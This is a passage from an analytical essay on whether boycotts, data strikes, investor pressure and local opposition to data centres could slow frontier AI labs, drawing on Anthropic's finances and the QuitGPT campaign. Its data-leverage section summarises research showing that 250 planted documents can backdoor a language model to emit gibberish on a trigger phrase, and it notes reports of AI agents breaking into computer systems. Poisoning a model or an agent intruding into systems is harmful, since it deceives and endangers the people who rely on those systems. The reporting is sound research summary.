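- It pays for all the computing power it has ordered, buys no more, and gets nothing further from investors.

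| | Revenue a year | Shortfall, year to September 2027 | Shortfall a year after that | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors stop, customers stay | $68 billion | $24 billion | $70 billion | Autumn 2030 |
| Subscriptions vanish as well | $56 billion | $36 billion | $82 billion | Spring 2030 |
| Business use halves instead | $40 billion | $52 billion | $98 billion | Summer 2029 |

The table shows how long the money already raised would last. Its dates aren't forecasts, because Anthropic's revenue is still growing and a company in trouble would cut costs long before it ran out of money.

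If every individual subscriber left Anthropic, its research could speed up at first. The company would lose about $12 billion a year, but it could sell the computing capacity those subscribers had used to waiting businesses or give it to its researchers. When the larger bills arrived, Anthropic would run out of money about half a year sooner than if they had stayed.

The company is already prepared to lose some revenue. According to The Indian Express, it estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, and it expects stricter enforcement to reduce that share. The revenue from those customers is about a third of what the company would lose if subscriptions disappeared.

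In a boycott by individuals alone, OpenAI could lose half its revenue and would have to ask investors for more money just after its main business had collapsed. Google would lose very little and might hire OpenAI's researchers. The boycott could therefore affect which lab leads more than how fast the field moves.

A fall in business use would hurt Anthropic more and could happen quickly, because many large customers have no long-term contract. Serving businesses probably takes about 22% of Anthropic's computing power. If businesses used Claude half as much, the share for research could rise from 66% to 77%, giving researchers about a sixth more chips. Anthropic would have to pay for most of those chips anyway. Roughly 80% of its contractual obligations could not be canceled or were due regardless of use, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders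 the Upper Hand* (2026).

From late 2027, Anthropic would owe an average of $116 billion a year for computing power and take in $40 billion. It could end its contract with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, on 90 days' notice after the first months of 2027. That would save about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Tom's Hardware, though the commitments in the table may already leave out some of this contract. Anthropic could end its agreement with Google or Amazon only if that company broke it.

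Anthropic could also rent its spare chips to others, as SpaceX did in 2026 when it leased Anthropic an entire data centre with over 220,000 chips (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*). Another lab would then keep using the chips, so progress across the field would slow mainly because companies ordered fewer new ones.

If investors lost confidence, Anthropic could carry on at first with the money it has, but its suppliers might not be able to. Many of them borrow to buy chips and put up buildings. According to The Standard, the amended filing warns that Anthropic may not get the capacity it has ordered if its partners can't raise the money. Either side can cancel $34.9 billion of Anthropic's contract with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on a building in time. A loss of confidence in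 the whole industry could reduce Anthropic's computing power in 2027 or 2028, well before Anthropic ran out of money.

Investors would have to be badly frightened before they cut AI funding enough to slow progress. On 5 November 2026, the Nasdaq 100 index of large American companies fell by 6.4%, and some investors talked of valuing Anthropic at $1.1 trillion, just over half the October figure. Two weeks later the company raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, which CBS News called a record in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

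Anthropic could run into financial difficulty even if it lost no customers. From October 2027, it needs revenue of about $138 billion a year to cover its commitments and other costs, which is twice its third-quarter rate. Understanding AI (2026) puts the revenue it needs higher, at hundreds of billions a year, and asks whether demand for Anthropic's coding tools is close to saturation. If businesses stopped increasing their use of AI, that could slow the labs more than losing every individual subscriber.

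### How much later stronger models would arrive

A loss of money can delay research only if it reduces computing power. Patel says that a lab's compute triples every year. At that rate, a one-time loss of 17% of its compute would put a lab about two months behind. A loss of 42%, the share of revenue Anthropic would lose if business use halved, would put it about six months behind. These figures assume that compute falls by the same share as revenue and then grows as fast as before. Anthropic's cash would keep its compute from falling that much for two or three years.

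A lasting slowdown in growth would matter much more than a single cut, because the gap would widen every year. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated its effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, counted in the time a skilled person needs. Time horizons and the computing power used in training both grew at steady exponential rates between 2019 and 2025.

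Whitfill and colleagues assume that ability depends on training compute and algorithms, and that algorithms improve because labs spend more compute on research. From these assumptions and the two steady trends, they derive that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grows half as fast, a time horizon that used to double every six months would take a year to double. They applied this rule to OpenAI's projections of its future compute, which showed growth slowing. On that path, models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than if the earlier trend had continued.

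Seven years is a very long delay to result from an ordinary slowdown in spending, unrelated to users leaving. The estimate has two weaknesses. When compute and ability both grow steadily for years, it is hard to tell how much of the gain in ability came from compute, because anything else that grew steadily would explain the gains equally well. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which has become much more important since 2025.

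The length of the delay depends heavily on whether algorithms would keep improving with fewer chips. A lab whose compute triples every year has 27 times as much after three years. If its compute only doubles each year, reaching that amount takes 4.75 years. If algorithms improve only as fast as compute grows, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the abilities the lab would have reached in three years arrive 21 months late.

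The delay is shorter if algorithms improve at their own pace. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is like doubling the lab's compute 1.5 times a year. Tripling the chips adds nearly 1.6 doublings, making 3.1 in total. If the number of chips only doubles, the total is 2.5, and the same abilities come about eight months late.

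The longer estimate is probably more accurate for the way people have done research so far. Labs spend most of their research compute on experiments, as Denain and Wu found, so with fewer chips they would also discover better algorithms more slowly. But researchers would presumably drop their least promising experiments first.

Cutting a lab's compute growth from tripling to doubling each year would also take a very large loss of money, since after three years the lab would have 70% less compute than it had planned. Individual subscribers provide perhaps 17% of Anthropic's revenue, so they couldn't cause that large a loss there by themselves. These delays would also slow the field only if every leading lab slowed down. If Anthropic fell 21 months behind and Google did not, AGI would probably still arrive at about the same time, from Google.

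### When users take chips away from research

In March 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT users create images with GPT-4o, and millions of people turned their photographs into cartoons. Altman wrote that the company's chips were "melting," and OpenAI temporarily limited how many images people could make. OpenAI's leaders later said they had moved computing power from research to keep up with demand. Heavier use therefore slowed OpenAI's research, at least for those weeks.

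Anthropic has had a similar shortage for longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic is about to become the first profitable AI lab* reported that it restricted some users' access when demand exceeded its capacity. It then rented the SpaceX data centre, mainly so that paying customers could use Claude more. Between July and September it also rented $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under its long-term ones.

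Paying customers bring in more money than it costs to serve them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $6.84 for each dollar it spent on serving them, and kept about $4.50 of that after serving costs, partners' fees and marketing. If it moved $1 billion worth of chips from research to paying customers for a year, researchers would lose that computing power now, but the company could have $4.5 billion more to spend later. These figures are averages, and the next customer probably brings in less than existing ones, but research probably still gains more later than it loses now.

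Free users use chips without paying. They accounted for at most 7% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, but OpenAI has far more of them. OpenAI gets some benefit from them in return, because some later subscribe, some see advertisements, and their numbers help attract investors. But a person who never pays, sees no advertisements and shares no conversations for training may slow AI progress slightly by using AI, unless they lead others to use it too.

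If many people gave up AI, computing power would also become cheaper for the labs that still wanted it. Patel reports that the price of renting chips at short notice had risen by over 40% from its low in February 2026, and that Google was paying SpaceX about twice that price for large, secure groups of chips. With fewer customers to serve, labs would bid less against each other, and the same research budget would buy more experiments. But chip-makers and cloud companies would respond to lower prices by building less, so this benefit would last only a few years.

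### AI that does AI research

Labs would depend on users in a different way if AI could develop better AI on its own. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop" and describes the steps towards it in *When AI builds itself*. At first people wrote all the code, then they copied short pieces from chatbots. By 2025 agents were editing whole files, and now they run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. In the last step, agents would build and train new models.

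Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making this the core of Anthropic's business plan, since the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. It has already made substantial progress. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The share of code is an imperfect guide, because people may still choose the experiments and interpret the results. But Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors in its amended filing that it may soon meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in May that there was a better than 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

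Automating AI research would make users' ideas and data less important. A lab with a hundred thousand AI systems doing research wouldn't have to wait for gamers to find a better way to prompt its models, and it could write its own practice problems instead of collecting them from programmers. It might still need users' money to pay for the chips that run these systems and their experiments.

Whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips is therefore a central question. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The answer depended on how they set up the analysis. In one version, researchers could easily substitute for compute, so a lab with enough AI researchers could keep up its pace without more chips. In the other, which allowed for the growing size of experiments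 on frontier models, extra researchers achieved little without extra compute. Data from four companies over about ten years isn't enough to show which version is right.

If the first version is right, a fall in demand would slow progress much less than the estimates above suggest. In the calculation about Anthropic, the company wouldn't run out of money until the summer of 2029 if business use halved. Clark thinks a model will probably have trained its successor by then. A lab that expected this could spend its remaining money on reaching that point and deal with the loss of customers afterwards.

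Customers could also become less attractive to a lab once AI can do the lab's research. Patel estimates that a chip able to run an AI software engineer as good as a person should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times its present price. If the discoveries a lab's AI researchers could make on such a chip were worth more than customers would pay for it, the lab might choose to serve fewer people, as long as it had enough cash to pay for its chips.

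### What subscribers, employers and investors can each do

An individual subscriber pays about $240 a year, but the same person may have much more influence at work. Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month. An employee who reaches that limit spends as much as 75 individual subscribers.

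The people who set such limits have even more influence. Muppidi and Hirsch reported that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is around $1.7 billion each, or as much as nine million subscribers would have paid over those months. But the company is becoming less dependent on them. Their share fell from 36% in the first quarter to 21% in the third, according to The Indian Express's figures, even though each spent more than ever.

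Employers have so far cut back on AI to save money, which doesn't necessarily slow its progress. Walmart has introduced spending limits, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said his company wanted to pay Anthropic less and eventually nothing. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% in the quarter after Buntz reported this. Microsoft is developing its own models, so money it saves on Claude may go to another AI project. An employer slows the field only if it buys less AI altogether or spends the money on a product that doesn't help fund frontier research.

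Investors control the largest sums. The roughly $105 billion that Anthropic raised in November equals what about 440 million subscribers pay in a year. Organising that many people would be very hard, but a few hundred large funds and companies could decide not to provide as much next time. However, shareholders usually want the company to grow, and any who want it to slow down can't outvote the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

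An investor who sells Anthropic shares also takes no money from the company, because another investor buys them. Selling can lower the share price, so Anthropic would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount later. But after November's sale, it may not need to raise more money for several years.

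## Whether boycotts and withheld data have worked

A customer who cancels a subscription reduces a lab's income, whereas an investor who sells shares takes no money out of the lab. QuitGPT, the best-known attempt to organise cancellations, began in January 2026 and asked people around the world to stop using ChatGPT.

The first causes of the QuitGPT boycott were political. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, was screening job applicants with a tool built on GPT-4. QuitGPT promised on its website to end the boycott when OpenAI's executives committed to stop donating to Trump, the Republicans and a fund that opposes politicians who want to regulate AI. Futurism reported that Brockman's donation was the last straw for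 one freelance programmer who was paying $20 a month for ChatGPT.

The campaign grew much faster after a dispute over military AI. In late February, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude, citing concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hours after the talks broke down, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, as Farrant (2026) recounts in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*. The organisers could now draw a simple contrast between OpenAI and a company that had refused the Pentagon's terms.

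### People who joined and people who left

In February the campaign's website claimed that more than 700,000 people had pledged to cancel their subscriptions, according to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*. The claimed total rose to 1.5 million by 2 March and 2.5 million within about a week. According to a footnote on the website, the total included anyone who had joined there or shared the campaign on social media, so many of these people may never have paid OpenAI anything. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) described the 2.5 million as a mixture of cancellations, pledges and shares.

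The organisers later estimated that they had caused just over 200,000 cancellations. They gave this figure in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose wrongdoing. By then they counted 4.5 million supporters, so fewer than one in twenty had cancelled because of the campaign. The interview's introduction wrongly credits QuitGPT with persuading over four million people to cancel.

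At $20 a month, 200,000 subscribers pay $48 million a year, or 0.2% of OpenAI's revenue at the rate it reported in March. The organisers also claimed to have cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but nobody could have observed such a fall because OpenAI's shares did not trade on an exchange. The $1.5 billion is about 31 times the lost fees, so they probably multiplied those fees by a ratio of company value to revenue. Psst.org did not verify either number.

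Better evidence comes from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. American uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher on Saturday 28 February than the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). One-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude reached first place in Apple's American app store that day, up from 124th a month earlier. On 2 March, for the first time, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT.

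A large percentage rise in uninstalls can involve few users, because few people delete an app on a normal day. If one user in 2,000 usually deletes ChatGPT each day, a 295% rise brings that to about one in 500. The number of Americans using ChatGPT that Saturday was 2% lower than the week before. It was 13% lower than on Friday, but Saturday is a poor day to compare with Friday because people use ChatGPT for work and school. Worldwide, ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

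Uninstalls stayed high into the spring, at 413% above the previous year's level in March and 132% above it in April, according to Sensor Tower figures that Futurism reported. But the app also had more users. eWeek's *ChatGPT Hits 1 Billion App Users As AI Trust Concerns Persist* puts the yearly growth in ChatGPT's monthly app users at 62%. Allowing for that growth, a user was roughly three times as likely to delete the app in March as a year earlier and 1.4 times as likely in April, so most of the surge had passed within two months.

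The boycott did not clearly slow ChatGPT's growth. The service gained about 100 million weekly users in the five months before the Pentagon deal and about as many in the five months after, reaching nearly 1 billion by 28 July, according to The Information.

OpenAI did have trouble with customers that spring. It missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses, and too many subscribers were leaving, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The boycott may have contributed, but competition had begun to hurt OpenAI much earlier. ChatGPT's share of the American market for AI apps fell from 69% to 45% in the year to January 2026, according to Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. He also calculates that in a much larger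 boycott, if ten million people left and 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose $10 million a month, or about 0.4% of the revenue it hoped for in 2026.

### A contract revised within days

OpenAI changed its agreement with the Pentagon almost at once. The original version allowed "all lawful purposes" and ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March the company announced an addition, published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The addition bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance, including with personal data it buys. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

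The part about purchased data closed a gap. Data brokers sell records of people's movements and web browsing, and the first version had mentioned only "private information", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman had asked the Pentagon to rework the contract after the backlash, and he told OpenAI's employees that announcing the deal so quickly "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". When Axios reported the new wording, nobody had formally signed it. The Intercept (2026) thought the company's muddled statements that week only raised more questions about how far it would go along with the government. The addition bans only intentional or deliberate surveillance, which leaves room to argue about what the Pentagon intended.

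It is hard to say how much of this the boycott achieved, because employees and civil liberties advocates were complaining at the same time, and Altman spent part of the weekend answering questions from the public online. The change came too early for lost subscriptions to affect OpenAI's finances much, so embarrassment is a more likely cause than lost money. OpenAI kept the contract, which was worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). In their later interview, the organisers were still demanding an end to the political donations.

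### Why the easiest boycotts don't slow an industry

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman thought QuitGPT could succeed because the best boycotts are narrow and easy, and cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds. In *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, republished by the Irish Examiner, he pointed out that Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, chose one bus system in 1955 rather than all of segregation, and avoided it for 381 days. He also cited the campaigns against Nestlé, which began in 1977, and Bud Light beer, in 2023, which gave buyers a clear target and plenty of alternatives. Campaigns to quit Facebook or Amazon failed, in his view, because they asked people to give up too much.

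The Montgomery bus boycott was hard on the people who took part, who walked for miles or organised car pools for over a year. Black passengers made up about three-quarters of the bus company's riders, a far larger share than QuitGPT ever claimed of ChatGPT's users. The boycott ended only after the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against segregated buses, in a case campaigners brought alongside it.

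Bud Light fits Bregman's rule better. Conservatives stopped buying it after the brand worked with a transgender influencer, and American sales fell by about 28% over the next three months. Switching was easy because another light beer was usually on the same shelf. But a boycott can also fail when switching is easy. In 2020 the head of Goya, a food company, praised President Trump, and opponents called for a boycott while supporters urged people to buy more. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) found that Goya's sales rose by 22% and returned to normal within three weeks. Many of the opponents had probably bought little from Goya before.

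In larger samples, boycotters get at least part of what they ask for about a quarter of the time. Monroe Friedman found roughly that rate among 90 American campaigns of the 1970s, and the sociologist Brayden King found a similar rate among boycotts that the national press covered between 1990 and 2005. The true rate is probably lower, because newspapers ignore many failed campaigns. King also found that press coverage mattered more than lost sales. Companies conceded more often when a boycott got a lot of attention and their reputation was already declining.

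That is close to what happened at OpenAI, and it limits how much we can expect a boycott to slow progress toward AGI. A company can easily protect its reputation by rewriting a clause or dropping an advertisement. Slowing its research would mean giving up the work its investors are paying for, and a company would have reason to do that only if the bad publicity were far more damaging.

QuitGPT's organisers weren't trying to slow AI. They told Psst.org that they were "not an anti-AI movement", and Bregman uses AI tools every day. The campaign's website recommended Gemini and Claude alongside smaller services. If 100 people cancel a $20 plan and 80 of them buy a $20 plan from another frontier lab, OpenAI loses $2,000 a month but the labs together lose only $400. Claude's revenue from in-app purchases rose 28% on 27 February and another 25% the next day, according to Lee. The boycott therefore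 tested whether customers can put pressure on one company, and part of the money they withdrew went to another company trying to build AGI.

Bregman's rule works against anyone who wants to slow AI with a boycott. Leaving one chatbot is easy because people can switch to another, but a boycott of every frontier lab removes those alternatives, so it is neither narrow nor easy. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* argues that even leaving ChatGPT is harder than changing beers for someone who has built it into their work.

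In *Quitting ChatGPT changes nothing*, Raffaele Ciriello, who lectures in information systems at the University of Sydney, rejects boycotts as a strategy. He says the alternatives to ChatGPT all have similar ties to governments. The American military reportedly used Claude in Venezuela and Iran, for example, and Google and Microsoft supply governments with computing and surveillance technology. He accepts that the Nestlé boycott changed how the company marketed infant formula, but says the unequal food system behind that marketing survived. He wants governments to break up dominant technology companies and build public AI systems instead.

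Ciriello is right that switching brands leaves the industry intact, but his title goes too far, because OpenAI did amend its contract. His list of tainted rivals is also a weaker argument than it looks, because a customer can reasonably prefer the company that refused a particular demand, even if that company has other military work. His remedies might not slow AI either. Breaking up the largest companies could reduce research funding, but it could also increase competition.

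### A call to give up all of it

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called for something much broader on 9 September 2026: a boycott of generative AI. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, he argues that the labs are taking enormous risks without the public's consent and have no serious plan for managing them. He had just read a post by an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%.

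Marcus fears catastrophes such as engineered germs, wars that begin with AI-generated disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure, but he doesn't expect extinction. He thinks today's models are a problem because they are unreliable, not because they are too clever. He therefore wants companies to pause building, or at least releasing, AI that people can't trust to follow instructions. He would end the boycott once they had solved that problem.

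He calls the boycott a last resort because he has lost faith in the American government, which he once hoped would act. But his answer to the objection that China would carry on is to make a deal with China, which only that same government could do. A boycott could still help if it frightened politicians into negotiating, but it would then be a way of demanding a law rather than a substitute for one.

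The call may have persuaded some people to quit, but it had no visible effect on the number of people using AI. Twenty days later, OpenAI announced that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, about 200 million more than in late July.

Activist groups did grow in those weeks. Sign-ups to PauseAI, an alliance of groups that campaign for a halt to frontier development, quadrupled after news in August and September of AI agents breaking into computer systems. The alliance gained 681 new volunteers in the week when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic whistleblower, warned that AI could kill everyone, according to a Guardian report summarised in Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*. Marcus published his call that same week, so nobody can separate the effect of his call from that of the warning. These volunteers joined a campaign for political action.

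Alberto tried to estimate how many people a boycott would need. He cites a 2018 experiment in which groups of about 20 people settled on a shared convention, then researchers planted members who pushed for a different one. The convention survived when less than a quarter of the group pushed for the change, but at a quarter the whole group could switch. A quarter of ChatGPT's audience was 225 million people in March and is 300 million now.

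The comparison probably makes a boycott look too easy. People follow a convention because they need to match one another, so each person who switches gives the rest a reason to follow. ChatGPT, however, remains just as useful to someone whose neighbour has stopped using it. Alberto acknowledges that the experiment wasn't about products, but he thinks the threshold for abandoning one might be lower. Alice Cecile, a programmer who fears that AI will do terrible harm, had already concluded in June, in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (2026), that boycotts might help but couldn't eliminate AI.

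### Withholding data instead of money

People who want to keep using AI can still stop supplying data, for instance by turning off the setting that lets OpenAI train on their new conversations. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li, Tilly and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways the public can use its data as a bargaining tool. In a data strike, people withhold or delete data to make a company's system worse. In data poisoning, they supply misleading data. In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor.

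Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) had already simulated the first of these in *"Data Strikes"*, using film ratings from the recommendation site MovieLens. They removed the ratings of a growing share of users, trained the recommendation system on the rest and measured how well it predicted what people liked. Large strikes made the predictions much worse than small ones, which did little damage. The researchers distinguished strikers from boycotters, who stop using a service but leave their ratings behind. When someone boycotts, the company loses a customer, but its recommendations for everybody else don't get worse.

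The shape of that result follows from diminishing returns. Suppose a system makes 7% more errors each time its training data is halved. The damage then grows like this:

| Users who withhold their data | Increase in errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 99% | 57% |

In this example, a strike by half of all users would hardly be noticeable, because most of the data they withheld would duplicate what the other half still supplied. A strike by people with rare knowledge could do more damage for its size, because fewer others could replace them.

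A film recommendation system also depends on its users much more than a frontier model does, because it has little to learn from except what people watch and rate. Frontier labs have other sources of data, such as paid experts, so even a complete data strike might make their models only slightly less capable.

A data strike also can't remove what a model has already learned. Training spreads the influence of each conversation across a huge number of parameters, and deleting the conversation afterwards doesn't change them. To reliably remove the conversation's influence, the company would have to retrain the model without it. A company facing a strike could keep selling its existing model and training new ones on the data it had stored.

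Withholding data would do damage slowly, as old data went out of date. A model might not learn about a new programming language, for example. Cursor is more vulnerable than most companies because it retrains its coding model every few hours on users' reactions to the latest version. If all its users opted out, that training would stop the same day, but Cursor could return to simulated tasks, where it already does much of its training.

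Moving data to a competitor may be the most powerful of the three methods, but it is also the least useful for slowing AI. In later simulations, Vincent and Hecht found that if 20% of users gave their data to a small rival, the rival could in some cases get 80% of the way to the larger company's best performance. Diminishing returns weaken a strike but strengthen this method, because the first data a company gets is the most valuable. A person who moves from ChatGPT to Claude and allows Anthropic to train on her chats contributes data in this way, even if she doesn't intend to.

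Poisoning training data takes fewer people. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. The number was about the same for small models and ones 20 times as large. But the models otherwise worked normally, so the attack is more of a security problem than a way to slow progress. It could also harm people who rely on the model.

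Companies that store and control what users write have resisted attempts to withhold it. In June 2023 volunteer moderators closed thousands of communities on the discussion site Reddit to protest new prices for outside access to its data. Reddit kept the prices, pressured the moderators to reopen and later sold Google access to the data for AI training. In May 2024 some programmers deleted or defaced their answers on the help site Stack Overflow after it made a deal with OpenAI. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the users.

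Website owners have more power than individual users. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the sites behind C4, a collection of web text widely used for training. Within a year, owners had told AI companies' crawlers not to collect about 5% of all the text, and more than a quarter of the text on the most important and best-maintained sites. This withdrawal was far larger than any users' strike. Models still improved quickly over the next two years, partly because labs had older copies, could pay for licences and were turning to training that needs less human text.

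Heavy use of AI may itself be reducing the supply of public data. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Programmers who would have asked questions publicly asked the chatbot instead. OpenAI could learn from those private conversations, but its smaller rivals couldn't.

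### Parents who would ban what they buy

Many people who worry about AI keep using it. A Pew survey of August 2026 found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned, according to Tom's Guide's *Would you give up ChatGPT to stop AI data centers?*. The same article quotes a Reddit user who wrote of AI models, "I use 3 regularly and would welcome their destruction." People facing a collective-action problem would behave this way, so it isn't necessarily hypocrisy.

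In *The Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), the economists Bursztyn, Imas, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues ran experiments to measure how much parents would pay for unrestricted AI tools for their teenagers' education. They varied what parents knew about other teenagers' AI use. Parents would pay more when more of the other teenagers used AI, and this social effect raised the amount by over 60%.

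The researchers then told some parents how unstructured use of AI might harm learning. These parents came to think less of the tools, and their support for banning AI in schools rose, but they were willing to pay just as much for the tools.

Both reactions can be reasonable, as a simple example shows. Suppose using AI lowers a child's learning by 3 points but gives the child an 8-point advantage over classmates who don't use it, or avoids an 8-point disadvantage against those who do. Each parent gains 5 points by buying it, whatever the others do. If all of them buy it, the advantages cancel out and every child is 3 points worse off. Now suppose parents learn that AI really lowers learning by 5 points. Each parent still gains 3 points by buying it, so demand needn't fall. But a ban would now spare every child a 5-point loss instead of a 3-point one, so support for a ban should rise.

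Parents seem to have been afraid of their children falling behind, rather than persuaded by other teenagers' use that the tools were good. In the follow-up experiments, learning how many others used AI hardly changed parents' opinion of its quality.

If that fear is common, campaigns that warn people about AI but leave the choice to them will mostly produce people who worry about AI and keep using it. A shared rule removes the reason for the fear, since a parent who accepts a school-wide ban knows that it covers classmates too. The experiments therefore support rules over personal restraint, and they suggest that high sales don't prove people would oppose restrictions.

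University students showed a similar pattern with social media. In an earlier study by some of the same economists, students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it, but they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, give it up. So people can also feel trapped when they choose for themselves, at least with a product they use mainly because others do.

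AI at work is different because much of its value doesn't depend on beating or joining other people. An accountant who finishes at four o'clock instead of six gains two hours even if every other accountant does the same. A ban would take those hours away, so adults may be less willing to support one than parents considering a school. Some adults use AI mainly to keep up with colleagues, but we can't tell how many from the parents' choices.

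The experiments are even weaker evidence about AGI. The parents were considering a limit on children's use of AI, and labs could keep developing it even if every school banned it. A school ban can also cover most of the classmates a parent is worried about, whereas a country that restricted AI development would still have to worry about companies abroad. Parents gave up nothing by supporting a ban in a survey, and they might feel differently if the ban took away their own tools or raised the price of something they need.

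## What politics, courts and agreements have done to the pace of AI

Warnings changed what rules those parents wanted but not what they would pay for, so people who hope for slower AI have reason to seek rules. By late 2026, they had sought rules from town councils, courts, the labs and the United Nations. Such an effort slows AI only if it delays work that nobody else does in the meantime.

### Residents against data centres

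A company usually needs local permission to build a data centre, so residents can directly affect the supply of computing power. In the United States, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. The total for all of 2025 was about $156 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion*. Opponents blocked or delayed another 45 projects, worth $68 billion, between April and June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (2026). By then, 843 opposition groups were active, in every state except Hawaii.

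Together that is $198 billion in six months, more than a quarter of the $745 billion that the largest data-centre companies expected to invest in 2026. But this comparison exaggerates the effect, because the totals mix cancelled projects with delayed ones, and a project's value may cover several years of building. Developers also often apply in more places than they mean to build, so a refusal may have little effect on how much they build. A data centre costs very roughly $10 billion per gigawatt without its chips and $50 billion with them, so the $198 billion of projects could need anywhere from 4 to 20 gigawatts of power.

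Even a large loss of compute would cause a fairly short delay. If labs ended up with 27% less compute than they had planned, and their compute tripled every year, they would reach the planned level between three and four months late. A 10% loss would delay them by about five weeks.

The real delay is probably shorter still, because developers can build elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large planned data centre called Project Blue, which would have used city water. The developer kept the site, outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began accepting applications again in 2022. Developers went across the strait to Johor, in Malaysia, which had about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021 and more than 1,000 megawatts built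 or planned in 2024.

Bans that cover more territory are harder to avoid. Legislators in 14 American states proposed statewide moratoriums on data centers in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first, according to Data Center Watch. If many states adopted moratoriums at once, companies might have to build abroad, where they would need new power supplies and, in some countries, American permission to import chips.

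Many opponents, however, object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, and companies can often meet those objections with money. Meta agreed to pay for seven gigawatts of power supply in Louisiana, and the local utility says the deal will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Other companies are building their own gas plants, which brings complaints about pollution but frees them from waiting for a grid connection. Residents have delayed many buildings and made others more expensive, but they have probably delayed AI itself by weeks at most.

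### Open letters and opinion polls

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no lab announced a pause. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded his own AI company, xAI, that same month and released its first chatbot in November. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he was describing its existing plans.

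The letter may have had more influence on governments. That November, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up a state institute to test frontier models. ChatGPT's popularity had also alarmed ministers, so the letter was at most part of the reason. Neither the summit nor the institute stopped anyone from training a model.

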